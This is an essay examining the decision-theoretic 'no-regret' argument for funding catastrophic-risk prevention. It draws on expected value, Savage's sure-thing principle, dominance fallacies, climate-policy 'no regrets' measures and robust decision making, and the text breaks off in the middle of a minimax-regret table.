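# Does it matter what one believes about the future? The no-regret argument for work on catastrophic risks

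## The question and the terms it needs

The no-regret argument for work on catastrophic risks holds that people should try to prevent or soften the worst disasters, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics or an asteroid impact, whatever they expect the future to bring. If the argument is right, people who disagree about how likely such a disaster is should still take the same action, so they don't need to settle their disagreement first. Writers on climate policy and AI policy use "no regret" for measures of roughly this kind. Testing the argument requires a few ideas from decision theory, the study of how to choose well without knowing how things will turn out.

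Suppose a foundation has $100 million and two proposals, one to buy insecticide-treated bed nets, which protect children from malaria, and one to prepare for a pandemic bad enough to threaten civilisation. The foundation's three advisers put the chance of such a pandemic this century at 1%, 5% and 50%. Does the foundation need to find out who is right before it spends the money?

Real funders face much the same choice. In August 2026 Coefficient Giving (2026), a philanthropic funder, announced its largest grant to date, $212 million towards the $276 million cost of buying and distributing mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell, the charity evaluator that recommended the grant, expects it to avert about 67,000 deaths (*Against Malaria Foundation*, 2026). At the full $276 million, that is roughly $4,100 per death averted. Coefficient Giving also funds pandemic preparedness.

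The advisers' disagreement is realistic too. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, in which specialists and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record on short-range questions) gave probabilities and tried to persuade each other. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the median superforecaster put the chance of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen at 0.8% and the median biorisk expert at 3%. For extinction from the same cause the figures were 0.01% and 1%, a hundredfold gap, though only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, did not materially move either side. A foundation that waits for its advisers to agree may wait a long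 time, which is much of the appeal of an argument that doesn't require their agreement.

### Actions, states and expected value

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a decision has three parts. Actions are the things the chooser can do. States are the ways the world might be, outside the chooser's control, that affect how the actions turn out. Each action combined with each state gives an outcome. A credence is the probability that a person gives to a state or an event, so each adviser's percentage is a credence. The expected value of an action is the sum of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

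EV(action) = Σ p(state) × value(action, state)

The usual rule is to take the action with the highest expected value. Say the foundation measures the value of an outcome in lives saved. At about $4,000 a life, $100 million spent on nets saves 25,000 people whether or not a pandemic comes. Suppose, for illustration, that the preparations would save a million people if a sufficiently dangerous pathogen emerged and nobody otherwise.

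| | Pathogen emerges | No pathogen emerges | Expected value at 1% | At 5% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic preparedness | 1,000,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Bed nets | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |

Under "Expected value at 1%", the entry for preparedness is 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10,000, and the entry for nets is 0.01 × 25,000 + 0.99 × 25,000 = 25,000. So the adviser who says 1% should recommend nets, and the other two should recommend preparedness. For this choice, the foundation needs to know whether the chance is nearer 1% or 5%, but not whether it is 5% or 50%, although that is by far the larger disagreement. The tournament's medians for an engineered catastrophe would lead to different recommendations, because preparedness would save an expected 8,000 lives at 0.8% and 30,000 at 3%, compared with 25,000 for nets.

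With other payoffs, the three advisers can agree despite their different forecasts. If the preparations would save ten million people, they save 100,000 lives in expectation even at 1%, which is more than the nets save, so all three advisers can recommend them. If the preparations would save only 40,000, the nets are better even at 50%, and all three can recommend the nets.

The sizes of the payoffs matter as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If being dry but encumbered scores 5, being wet 0, and being dry and unencumbered 10, taking the umbrella has the higher expected score, 5 against 4. If the scores are 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes rank in the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected score, 4.4 against 4.

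A state has to lie outside the chooser's control, so the state in the first column of the foundation's table is the emergence of a dangerous pathogen, not a pandemic that kills a great many people, which the preparations might prevent. The table is also very coarse, since pathogens differ in many ways that affect how many people respirators would save. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, discusses the philosopher James Joyce's proposal that a chooser may rely on such a simplified table to the extent that there is reason to believe a fully detailed one would give the same answer. That belief is partly about the future.

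### Catastrophic risk, existential risk and the usual case for priority

Catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would kill or severely harm a large share of humanity. The threshold for "large" is a convention; the tournament's organisers set it at a tenth of humanity dying within five years. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. An event that killed 99% of people but allowed an eventual recovery would be catastrophic but not existential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, points out that a sufficiently horrible global tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential disaster even if the species survived. The exact definition remains unsettled. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses, among other things, whether to define the concept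 by lost potential or by lost expected value.

Much of the work on these risks is fairly mundane. Coefficient Giving has supported pandemic preparedness by funding a stockpile of respiratory protection for workers who keep critical infrastructure running, and the development of far-UVC, a form of ultraviolet light for disinfecting air. The main task with asteroids is to find them. According to *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021), NASA's Spaceguard Survey had cost $71 million by 2012 and had tracked over 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across. Work on AI includes technical research on making systems do what their developers intend, and policy work on cooperation between countries and companies.

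The usual case for giving existential risk priority multiplies a very large future by a small change in the probability that it happens. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) measures the size of the future by its expected value, just as a 1% chance of £300 is worth £3. A 0.1% chance that humanity survives for the billion years that Earth stays habitable, with ten billion people living in each century, gives 100 trillion expected future people. If a $20 billion asteroid-deflection system cuts the chance of an extinction-level impact this century from one in a million to one in two million, multiplying that reduction by 100 trillion gives 50 million expected lives saved. That is $400 per life, a tenth of what it costs to save a life with bed nets. Bostrom's earlier essay "Astronomical Waste" reached a similar conclusion. For someone who counts all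 welfare equally and is neutral about risk, it said, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" (quoted in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*).

The multiplication depends on moral premises as well as forecasts. One is that a future life is worth as much as a present one, and another is that the existence of additional good lives is a benefit. Greaves and colleagues acknowledge that some people reject the second premise and think we are morally required to make lives good, but not to create more of them. Those people may see much less to regret in extinction.

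### Three versions of the claim

The no-regret claim is that one should do the same work on catastrophic risks whatever one forecasts. People can mean three things by this, and the evidence needed to establish the weakest would not be nearly enough to establish the other two.

The worth-doing version is the claim that some such work has benefits greater than its costs on every credible forecast. The foundation's preparations probably meet this standard. Even on the 1% forecast, $100 million would save 10,000 lives in expectation, at $10,000 each, and few people would call that money wasted. But the nets also meet the standard, at $4,000 a life, so the worth-doing version doesn't settle which proposal a foundation with one budget should fund.

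That requires the best-option version, on which such work does more good than every other use of the same resources on every credible forecast. Greaves and colleagues come close to claiming this when they write that "even on the most cautious estimates" work for the long-term future should do many times as much good as anything aimed at the short term. The pandemic figures in Greaves and MacAskill are less favourable. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance that a pandemic causes extinction within a hundred years at about 1 in 22,000, and assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would lower that chance by 1% of its value. Each $100 then adds 200 million expected future people if the expected size of the future is 10<sup>24</sup> lives, and 200 if it is 10<sup>18</sup>. If it is 10<sup>14</sup>, the 100 trillion of the asteroid example, each $100 adds 0.02. Nets save 0.025 lives for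 the same money, so they do slightly more good if the future is that small.

The forecast of the pandemic makes an even larger difference. The 1 in 22,000 figure is an average drawn from research whose three methods produced estimates from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. With a future of 10<sup>14</sup> lives, $100 yields less than a thousandth of a life on the lowest estimate and eight lives on the highest. Greaves and MacAskill deliberately assumed a high cost for the health spending, and they estimate that work on AI risk would outperform nets even with the smallest future, by 100 lives to 0.025. They also say that no hard quantitative evidence exists to guide estimates for AI safety work, so that margin depends on the kind of judgements about the future that the best-option version was supposed to make unnecessary.

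"Every credible forecast" is a demanding standard even where the evidence is good. GiveWell's best guess was that the Congo grant is 16 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, and its minimum for funding is 6 times. Its sensitivity analysis put the 25th percentile at 5.4, below that minimum. GiveWell made the grant anyway because it thought the grant would meet the minimum in most plausible cases. That reasoning is sensible, but it supports a weaker claim than the best-option version makes. "Every other use" is also a demanding standard, because the alternatives include other ways of helping the distant future. Forethought argues that many of these match existential risk reduction in expected value, even for people who already accept that the long-term future matters most.

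The forecasts-don't-matter version is the still stronger claim that there is no need to make or improve forecasts, since the choice is the same either way. Suppose the best-option version is true of the foundation's choice, as it is for the three advisers when the preparations would save ten million people. A fourth adviser then puts the chance of a dangerous pathogen at 0.1%. On that forecast, the preparations would save 10,000 lives in expectation, and the nets are the better option. To reject the forecast, the foundation needs grounds for thinking that 0.1% is not credible, and it can get those only by doing some forecasting. It also has to decide other things, such as how much to spend and how soon, and a forecast that makes no difference to the choice between the two proposals may determine those decisions.

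### The ordinary view

Most people would say that what we believe about the future shapes what we do, and that we should therefore take care to believe what is true. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom defends this view against a paper on nanotechnology by Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, who come close to saying that forecasts don't matter. They call predictability "irrelevant" and argue that preparing for the future takes a base of knowledge, the capacity to learn from experience, attention to the present, and resilient institutions. Bostrom replies that each of these depends on prediction. Experience is a guide only if the future will resemble the past in the relevant ways. Watching the present helps only if present trends will last, or at least bear on what comes next. Building a resilient institution requires predicting which kinds will be resilient. Strictly speaking, even lifting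 a glass involves a forecast that drinking will quench one's thirst.

Bostrom grants that plans which hold up under many contingencies are often a good idea, but he thinks they are only part of what we need, because there may be traps that we can avoid only with foresight. The beliefs that deserve attention include conditional ones, about what will happen if someone takes a certain action or some development occurs. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, for example, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI language models gained several specified abilities. The figures for lives saved in the foundation's table are also conditional predictions, since they depend on an estimate of what respirators would do in a pandemic that has not happened.

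This seems enough to defeat the forecasts-don't-matter version as a general rule. It does not show that every forecast matters to every choice, and Bostrom does not say that it does. The foundation could accept the whole reply and still decline to pay for a study of whether the chance is 5% or 50%, since on its figures the answer would not change the grant. It cannot ignore the 1% forecast in the same way, because the preparations do more good if a pathogen emerges and the nets do more if none does. If one proposal were at least as good in both cases and better in one, it would dominate the other, in decision theorists' terms, and the foundation could choose it without a forecast.

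## When the best action is the same in every possible future

The best-known example of a choice that needs no forecast comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972). A businessman is thinking of buying a property, and he believes that the next presidential election affects how attractive the purchase is. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican candidate was going to win, and also if he knew the Democratic candidate was. So he buys without knowing who will win. Savage knew of almost no other principle of choice that people accept so readily, though he added that it settles a decision "all too seldom".

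Savage called it the sure-thing principle. It concerns an event B (here a Republican win) and two acts, f (not buying) and g (buying). If a person would not prefer f to g whether they learned that B was true or that it was false, they do not prefer f to g now. If they would also definitely prefer g in one of those cases, and do not regard that case as virtually impossible, they definitely prefer g now.

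The arithmetic of expected value shows why the election forecast drops out. If p is the probability of a Republican win, then

advantage of buying = p × (advantage if the Republican wins) + (1 − p) × (advantage if the Democrat wins)

Suppose buying is better by $50,000 if the Republican wins and by $10,000 if he loses. Whatever the chance of a Republican win, the expected advantage lies between those two amounts, so the businessman should buy. The forecast still affects the size of the advantage, which can matter. If the seller raises the price by $20,000, the advantages become $30,000 and −$10,000, and the businessman should buy only if he thinks the Republican has more than a 25% chance of winning.

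Even at the original price, the businessman still has to forecast what the property would be worth under each party, and he may be quite unsure about both. The sure-thing principle allows for this because it compares the two acts given each election result, even if their outcomes are still uncertain. Dominance is stricter because it compares the outcomes themselves, in states described in enough detail to determine what each act would lead to.

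### Why some states drop out

Savage considered the sure-thing principle loose because it refers to what a person would prefer on knowing something, and he built his theory on a more exact postulate. Suppose two acts have the same outcome as each other in every state where B is false. Under this postulate, replacing those shared outcomes with any other shared outcomes does not change which act the person should prefer.

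Suppose two suppliers each offer a foundation a stockpile of respirators at the same price. If a dangerous pathogen emerges, one stockpile would save 1 million people and the other 1.2 million. If none emerges, both would sit unused. The expected advantage of the better stockpile is 200,000 lives multiplied by the chance of a pathogen, so it is the better buy whether that chance is 1% or 50%. It would still be the better buy if unused respirators were scrapped, as long as that was true of both stockpiles.

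Gallow's *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* gives the example of a bet on whether the world will end tonight. No money will change hands if it does, so you can decide whether to take the bet by supposing that it won't. But people can't always plan as if the world will go on. If the world ends next year, retirement savings will be worthless, while someone who spent the money instead will have had some enjoyment from it first. Saving and spending have different outcomes even if the world ends, so the probability of that happening matters.

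Dominance appeals to people who disagree about the future because they can apply it without agreeing on probabilities. Savage thought this was much of the reason it mattered to British and American statisticians. If several people rank outcomes the same way, they must also rank certain acts the same way. The condition about outcomes is easy to overlook, and people who value future lives differently may not meet it.

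Whether an action is best in every state also depends on what people count as an outcome. Savage imagines someone who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket to take on a picnic. The outcomes that matter are things like swimming with friends or sitting on a hot beach with a racket and no way to use it, and these depend on where the picnic is. The location would make no difference if the outcome were just owning the item. The value of a stockpile of respirators likewise depends on what happens. Someone who treats "being prepared" as the outcome can make preparation look good in every state, but only by leaving out what the preparations are for.

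Most precautions don't dominate the alternative. In another of Savage's examples, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first protects the other five if it is rotten. If it is good, breaking it straight into the bowl gives the same omelette without a saucer to wash. The cook's decision therefore depends on how likely the egg is to be rotten and how much trouble it is to wash a saucer.

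### When the choice changes the state

The cook cannot make the egg rotten by choosing the bowl. Dominance requires this kind of independence, and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey showed what happens without it. His book *The Logic of Decision*, whose first chapter has a section called "Dominance, and a Fallacy", discusses an argument for nuclear disarmament. Suppose that a disarmed country would fare better than an armed one if war broke out, and also better if peace held. Disarmament then seems to be the right choice whatever the chance of war. With made-up scores, the table might look like this:

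| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weapons | −100 | 0 |
| Disarm | −90 | 5 |

If the chance of war is 30% either way, keeping the weapons has an expected value of −30 and disarming −23.5, so disarming is better, as the argument implies. But people who favour nuclear weapons usually do so because they think the weapons deter attack. If keeping them lowers the chance of war to 5%, the expected value of keeping them is −5, and disarming is much worse. Jeffrey identifies the missing premise as the requirement that the probabilities of war and peace be "the same, no matter which act is performed" (quoted from the book in the blog post *Commonplaces and Comments 5*, 2011).

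An advocate of disarmament could try to supply that premise by arguing that the weapons deter deliberate attacks but make accidental war more likely, and that the two effects cancel out. In that case the argument is valid, but the claim that the effects cancel out is a difficult forecast. The advocate could instead give up dominance and argue directly from the probabilities. McMahan (1986) describes someone who thinks Soviet domination would be better than death in a nuclear war, and who therefore favours a policy that makes war less likely even if it makes domination more likely. That could be a good argument for disarmament, but it depends on what one expects each policy to do.

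An ancient argument uses the same faulty reasoning to recommend doing nothing at all. The oldest surviving full statement of it is in Cicero's *de Fato* (*On Fate*), from 44 BC. The argument goes that if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you see a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, you won't either way, so there is no point in seeing one. The Greeks named this the lazy argument, and Cicero remarks that anyone who followed it would do nothing all their life. He also points out that it works just as well without fate, if it has always been either true or false that you will recover.

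Chrysippus, a Stoic philosopher who believed in fate, replied that some fated events include what people do. It may be settled that Socrates will die on a certain day whatever he does. But if it is settled that Laius will father Oedipus, it makes no sense to add "whether or not he sleeps with a woman". Likewise, Milo cannot compete at the Olympic games without an opponent. Chrysippus called such events "confatal". Your recovery may be one of them, in which case fate has settled both that you will see a doctor and that you will get better. Cicero reports that Carneades, a critic of the Stoics, was not satisfied with this reply and argued that if a chain of earlier causes produced everything, nothing would be in our power. Since some things are in our power, Carneades concluded, not everything happens by fate. This is an objection to the Stoic belief in fate. The lazy argument still fails,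 because even if your recovery is certain, seeing the doctor may be what causes it.

People can make this mistake without believing in fate. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. He overlooks that studying makes him more likely to pass. Likewise, someone who says that precautions are a waste whether or not humanity is going to survive the century overlooks that precautions make survival more likely.

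Choosing the states more carefully avoids this mistake. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, say that anyone who wants to use dominance should look for states whose probabilities the choice does not affect, then check whether one action is still best in all of them. They illustrate this with smoking. If the states are "you will get cancer" and "you won't", smoking seems to dominate, since it adds some pleasure in both. If the states are "smoking causes cancer" and "it doesn't", smoking is worse in the first and better in the second. The second pair of states is the one to use, because a person's decision to smoke doesn't affect whether smoking causes cancer. This doesn't settle whether to smoke, but it shows that the smoker needs to find out whether smoking causes cancer.

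Decision theorists disagree about what it takes for a choice to "change" the probability of a state. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might make people both more inclined to smoke and more prone to cancer. If so, causal decision theorists would ignore the correlation, because smoking would not cause the cancer. Evidential decision theorists count an action as worse if it is evidence of a bad state, even if it does not cause that state. The dispute makes little difference to asteroid deflection or respirators, because these would themselves cause the reduction in deaths. However, Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, offer counterexamples to dominance even in its causal form.

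### Splitting the future into three

The same care is necessary with catastrophic risk. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost 1,000, in whatever units one likes, and that work to prevent it costs 1. The obvious way to divide up the future is into "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe":

| | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Act | −1,001 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −1,000 | 0 |

The work is supposed to make the catastrophe less likely, so the chance of being in the first column depends on whether anyone does it. Doing nothing appears to dominate because it is better by 1 in both columns, but that comparison ignores the work's effect on the odds. By the same reasoning, nobody should ever work to prevent anything.

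Savage's discussion of the omelette suggests a better table. The cook might not know whether one rotten egg would really spoil a six-egg omelette. Savage's answer is to recognise four states, since the egg may be good or rotten and the answer to the cooking question may be yes or no. For a catastrophe, the two questions are whether it would happen if people did nothing, and whether it would happen if they did the work. If the answers are yes and no, the work is what averts it. If both are yes, it happens regardless, and if both are no, it never happens. The remaining possibility, no and then yes, is that the work itself causes the catastrophe. Setting that one aside for the moment leaves three states:

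| | Averted only if we act | Happens regardless | Never happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | −1 | −1,001 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −1,000 | −1,000 | 0 |
| Advantage of acting | +999 | −1 | −1 |

Now neither action dominates. If q is the probability of "averted only if we act", the expected advantage of acting is 999q − (1 − q), or 1,000q − 1. That is positive only if q is above the break-even probability of 0.1%.

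How the rest of the probability divides between the other two states doesn't matter, because acting loses 1 in both. An optimist may be almost sure that no catastrophe is coming, and a pessimist may be almost sure that nothing can stop it, but each should do the work if they give more than a 0.1% chance to the state in which it succeeds, and not if they give less. They may well disagree about that chance too, and that disagreement can affect what each should do.

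One can also keep the original two columns and correct the probabilities. Schmidtz and Wright explain that each state has a single probability in Savage's framework, while in Jeffrey's its probability can differ between actions. Suppose "averted only if we act" has a 2% chance and "happens regardless" has a 1% chance. The probability of catastrophe is then 3% if nobody does the work and 1% if somebody does. The expected loss is 30 from doing nothing and 11 from acting, which includes 1 for the work itself. Acting is therefore better by 19, the same figure that the three-column formula gives.

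The table also shows that forecasts would not matter if the work were free. Acting would then be better by 1,000 where it averts the catastrophe and would make no difference in the other two states. Those states could be ignored, as the warehouse full of unused respirators could, and acting would dominate. If the work costs anything, acting is worse in those two states, so their probability matters again. At a cost of 0.001 instead of 1, acting would be worthwhile if the chance of averting the catastrophe were greater than one in a million. Many people would treat that as a choice that needs no forecast, and in practice they might be right. But they would still be relying on a belief that the chance is greater than one in a million, which is open to doubt for some proposed disasters.

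Work that costs money can still be free on balance if it has other benefits. Ultraviolet lamps that disinfect the air in an office might pay for themselves by preventing colds and flu, even if no pandemic ever comes. But the work is dominant only if its other benefits cover the cost in every state, including the one where the catastrophe happens regardless. If an unstoppable pandemic arrived a month after someone installed the lamps, they would have prevented few colds by then.

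The cost also depends on the version of the no-regret claim. The worth-doing version compares an action with leaving the money unspent, and lamps that paid for themselves in every state would be at least as good as that. The best-option version also counts what the money could have done elsewhere, such as saving 25,000 lives with bed nets. Respirators save nobody in states where they stay in a warehouse, so they cannot dominate the nets.

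So dominance supports the no-regret claim only where the work has no net cost. Such work may exist, but people would have reason to do it anyway. Most of the money spent on preventing catastrophes buys something that will prove unnecessary if the catastrophe was never going to happen. The funder then has some regret, meaning the gap between what the money did and the most it could have done. The case for spending it has to be that the possible gain is large enough and likely enough to justify the loss.

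### Predicting what one will decide

The three-state table doesn't require an estimate of how likely it is that the work will get done, but ordinary forecasts of catastrophe include one. In the example where the chance of catastrophe is 3% without the work and 1% with it, a forecaster who is sure that the government will do the work should say 1%. If the government then reads her forecast, concludes that a 1% risk is tolerable, and cancels the programme, the risk rises to 3%. Her forecast was reasonable, but it was low because she expected the government to do the work, so it gave the government no reason to cancel the programme.

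If the government makes the forecast itself, it seems to need to know what it will decide before it can say how likely the catastrophe is, but it wants to know how likely the catastrophe is before it decides. Jeffrey's solution, in *Decision*, is that a person who is deciding treats the probabilities of the options as inputs, which change through deliberation rather than observation. The probability of the effect given each option stays fixed. If a is the probability that the government will do the work, its overall forecast is 3% − 2% × a. This falls from 3% to 1% as the government makes up its mind to act, but the probability of catastrophe remains 3% without the work and 1% with it. Those are the two forecasts the government needs, and it can make them without predicting its own choice.

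Some philosophers think there is a deeper conflict, because someone who is already certain what will happen has nothing left to decide. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, a draft for the Aristotelian Society, argues that this is a mistake. She distinguishes predicting from deciding. You might predict that you will lose a match because the evidence shows that your opponent is better, or decide to lose it because you see some reason to. You expect to lose in both cases, but for different kinds of reasons, and no amount of evidence can substitute for a decision. Hieronymi imagines that neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain and tell you, credibly, that they will make you decide to go for a walk at lunchtime. You can predict the walk with confidence, but you still won't walk intentionally until you decide to.

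The prediction also doesn't make the decision pointless. A person can be certain that they will marry their partner because they know what they care about, but they still have to decide to do it. Hieronymi contrasts this with a genetic condition that has a 30% chance of becoming a terminal illness, whatever the patient does. The illness is less certain than the marriage, but no decision can affect it. She thinks a "fatalistic attitude" is reasonable only in cases like the illness, where a person can plan around the outcome but can't change it. This is close to Chrysippus's point about the doctor. So a confident forecast that people will survive a possible catastrophe is no reason to stop working on it if that work is part of what makes survival likely. And if an asteroid can't be deflected, there is no reason to try, even when it is very uncertain whether it will hit.

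Hieronymi's harder cases are those in which people expect to decide badly. Savage's theory treats a series of decisions as the choice of a single plan at the start, but a plan is useful only if the person is willing to carry it out. Professor Procrastinate, a standard example in this literature, has strong reasons to write a review and can predict that he won't. Hieronymi thinks he can reasonably take this weakness into account. He should either find a way to make himself write the review, perhaps with a bet that raises the stakes, or decline the invitation. Accepting it and simply resolving to do better would be irresponsible.

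This reasoning has limits. Hieronymi borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen White about Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. Pierre expects to betray a friend's secret sooner or later, so he tells it now, while it will impress people. White objects that Pierre is using his own expected wrongdoing to get something he would otherwise have to give up. The case would be different if Pierre told the secret now because he expected to blurt it out later, when it would do more harm.

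Funders and governments can be in the same position as Procrastinate, since much of the work on catastrophic risk takes years of follow-through. A survey that finds a dangerous asteroid is of little use if nobody pays to deflect it. Similarly, suppose the respirator stockpile that would save 1.2 million people needs new filters every year, and would save only half a million without them. The foundation can still choose between the two stockpiles without knowing how likely a pathogen is, but it has to predict whether it will keep paying for the filters.

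## What "no regret" means in climate policy and AI policy

Climate economists call work on a threat "no regrets" if its other benefits cover its cost, so people can justify it without forecasting the threat. Writers on AI policy have borrowed the phrase, but they usually use it more loosely, for measures that would be useful in many futures. Decision theorists also have a rule called minimax regret, which is to choose the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. A measure can pass one of these tests and fail the others, so it matters which one an advocate means.

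### Measures worth doing anyway

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defined no-regrets measures in its 1995 *Summary for Policymakers* on the economics of climate change. They are measures whose benefits, such as lower energy bills and less local air pollution, equal or exceed their cost to society, not counting the benefits of limiting climate change. The IPCC also calls them "measures worth doing anyway."

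Suppose insulating a house costs $1,000 and saves $1,200 in heating. The owner comes out $200 ahead even if greenhouse gases turn out to be harmless, so she can decide to insulate without a view about the climate. But she still needs a view about fuel prices, because if they halved she would save only $600 and lose $400.

A measure like this easily meets the worth-doing version of the no-regret claim, but climate change adds nothing to the case for it. The IPCC gave several reasons for governments to go beyond no-regrets measures, including the risk of net damage from climate change and people's aversion to risk. These reasons depend on what one thinks the climate may do. In the same summary, it put a high value on better information, for example about how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, to help decide what to do after the no-regrets measures.

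In 1995 the IPCC reported agreement that energy efficiency could rise perhaps 10–30% above its trend over two to three decades, at no net cost or at a saving. Estimates for larger programmes varied more. For holding rich countries' emissions at 1990 levels, most estimates fell between an annual gain of 0.5% of GDP and an annual loss of 2%.

Many economists are suspicious of free measures, because if insulation paid for itself, homeowners should already have installed it. The IPCC's *No Regrets Options*, part of its next assessment, explains the dispute with a curve that shows the deepest emissions cut an economy can make at each level of output. An economy on the curve has to give up output to cut emissions further, while an economy below it is wasting something and can cut emissions and raise output at once. "Bottom-up" studies, which add up the costs of particular technologies, mostly assume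 that the economy starts below the curve, while "top-down" models of the whole economy assume that it starts on the curve. Each side has therefore largely settled whether free measures exist before it calculates anything. The IPCC's *National and Regional Cost Studies Assuming Large Potentials for Efficiency Gains* describes a "lasting controversy between believers and non-believers".

Even where there is waste, getting rid of it may cost more than it saves. The IPCC's *Global, Regional, and National Costs and Ancillary Benefits* reports agreement that some no-regrets potential exists, and treats the cost of removing the obstacles to it as the key question. Fuel subsidies are an example. Studies that the IPCC cited in 1995 estimated that phasing them out would cut global emissions by 4–18% and raise real incomes. But governments often keep subsidies for social reasons and may find them hard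 to remove.

Economists still disagree about this. *The Costs of 'Costless' Climate Mitigation* (Kotchen, Rising and Wagner, 2023) compares the IPCC's recent bottom-up estimates with three leading economic models. The IPCC estimated that measures that save more money than they cost could cut emissions in 2030 by 16%, while the economic models contain no such measures. For all measures costing up to $50 a tonne, the IPCC estimated a 43% cut and the models averaged 26%. Without the money-saving measures, the IPCC's figure would be 27%, so those measures account for nearly all of the disagreement.

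Kotchen and colleagues suspect that both sides are partly wrong. The IPCC's estimate counts money but omits losses that are harder to measure. An electric car may be cheaper over its lifetime than a petrol car, but some drivers are used to petrol cars or prefer how they perform, and would lose something by switching. The economic models may leave out real waste, and environmental policies have often cost considerably less than top-down analyses predicted.

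The same doubts apply to precautions against catastrophe. If ultraviolet lamps paid for themselves by preventing colds and flu, one would expect employers to have bought them already. There may be a good reason they haven't, such as that the employer pays for the lamps while much of the benefit goes to workers' families, but there may also be a cost that nobody has counted.

### Measures useful in many futures

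Most work on AI risk would not be worth the money if the risk were unreal, and few of its advocates claim that it would. *Planning and Preparedness*, from the American policy research organisation RAND, comes close to the climate sense when it asks which "no regret" investments would benefit societies whether or not a new risk materialises. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, uses the phrase more loosely in *Import AI 405*, a newsletter issue from March 2025. He calls several policies "no regret" because they would help if powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040. Powerful AI arrives in all three cases, so a policy could be useful in each of them and still be a waste of money if powerful AI never arrived.

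A programme can also be useful in every scenario without being worth its cost. If it costs $10 million and brings $1 million of benefits whichever scenario occurs, it always makes a net loss of $9 million.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used a more systematic test in *AI Preparedness*. Evaluators judged over forty policies for Europe against five futures. In "Plateau", AI progress slows, and in "Takeoff", AI systems fully automate their own improvement. The other three centre on dominant companies, rivalry between the United States and China, and international cooperation. The evaluators also considered how urgent, difficult and politically feasible each policy was. CFG kept the twenty that did well across the scenarios and calls them "robust".

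These policies partly depend on one another. CFG warns against adopting only some of them, because "missing components undermine the whole". For example, it recommends a jointly governed European laboratory for advanced AI, but the laboratory needs computing power that would come from another policy on the list. A government that isn't confident of getting that computing power could well regret building the laboratory.

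RAND analysts have spent decades developing robust decision making, a more formal way to look for plans that hold up in many futures. Lempert and Popper say it grew out of work they began separately in the early 1990s, on problems that included climate change and the transition of eastern European economies from communism. They look for actions that should do reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, "no matter what future comes to pass". *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (2013), by Lempert, Popper and colleagues, contrasts this with using models and data to describe a single best-estimate future.

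Analysts run a proposed plan through a computer model many times, under different assumptions about the future. They look for conditions shared by the runs in which the plan does badly, revise the plan to cope with those conditions, and test it again.

Robert Lempert and David Groves, also of RAND, did this for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a Southern California water agency, in results published in 2010. They found that the agency's long-term plan could lead to high costs if rainfall dropped sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked through to the groundwater. Allowing the agency to adapt the plan over time eliminated 72% of the high-cost outcomes. A revised plan eliminated more than 80%. Under this plan, the agency would speed up its groundwater storage and water recycling, keep monitoring supply and demand, and, if it projected a shortage,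 invest in efficiency and capturing storm water.

The agency could learn all this without agreeing on how likely a dry future was, which is an advantage. But the 80% is a share of the bad outcomes in the model, and doesn't measure how likely they are. If the remaining bad outcomes were the most likely ones, the revised plan would be much less reassuring. Whether faster spending on recycling is worthwhile also depends partly on how likely dry conditions are. And the plan relies on forecasting, because the agency makes the later investments only if it expects a shortage.

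Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, argues that seeking predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous on problems such as climate change. That is a good reason not to rely entirely on one prediction, but it doesn't support the version of the argument in which forecasts don't matter, because the method depends on conditional predictions about what each plan would do in each future. Someone also has to choose the futures. In a forum exchange about *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, a defender of such methods concedes that this choice can be arbitrary but thinks there are reasonable ways to make it. Water planners can at least draw on long records of rainfall and demand. CFG had to develop its five AI futures through expert workshops, so "robust" there means that a policy did well in five futures experts thought worth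 considering.

### Minimax regret

Minimax regret, which Savage introduced, gives an answer even to someone who refuses to estimate any probabilities. In the prevention table, work that costs 1 can avert a loss of 1,000, but only in one of the three states. The regrets are:

| | Averted only if we act | Happens regardless | Never happens | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
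| Do nothing | 999 | 0 | 0 | 999 |

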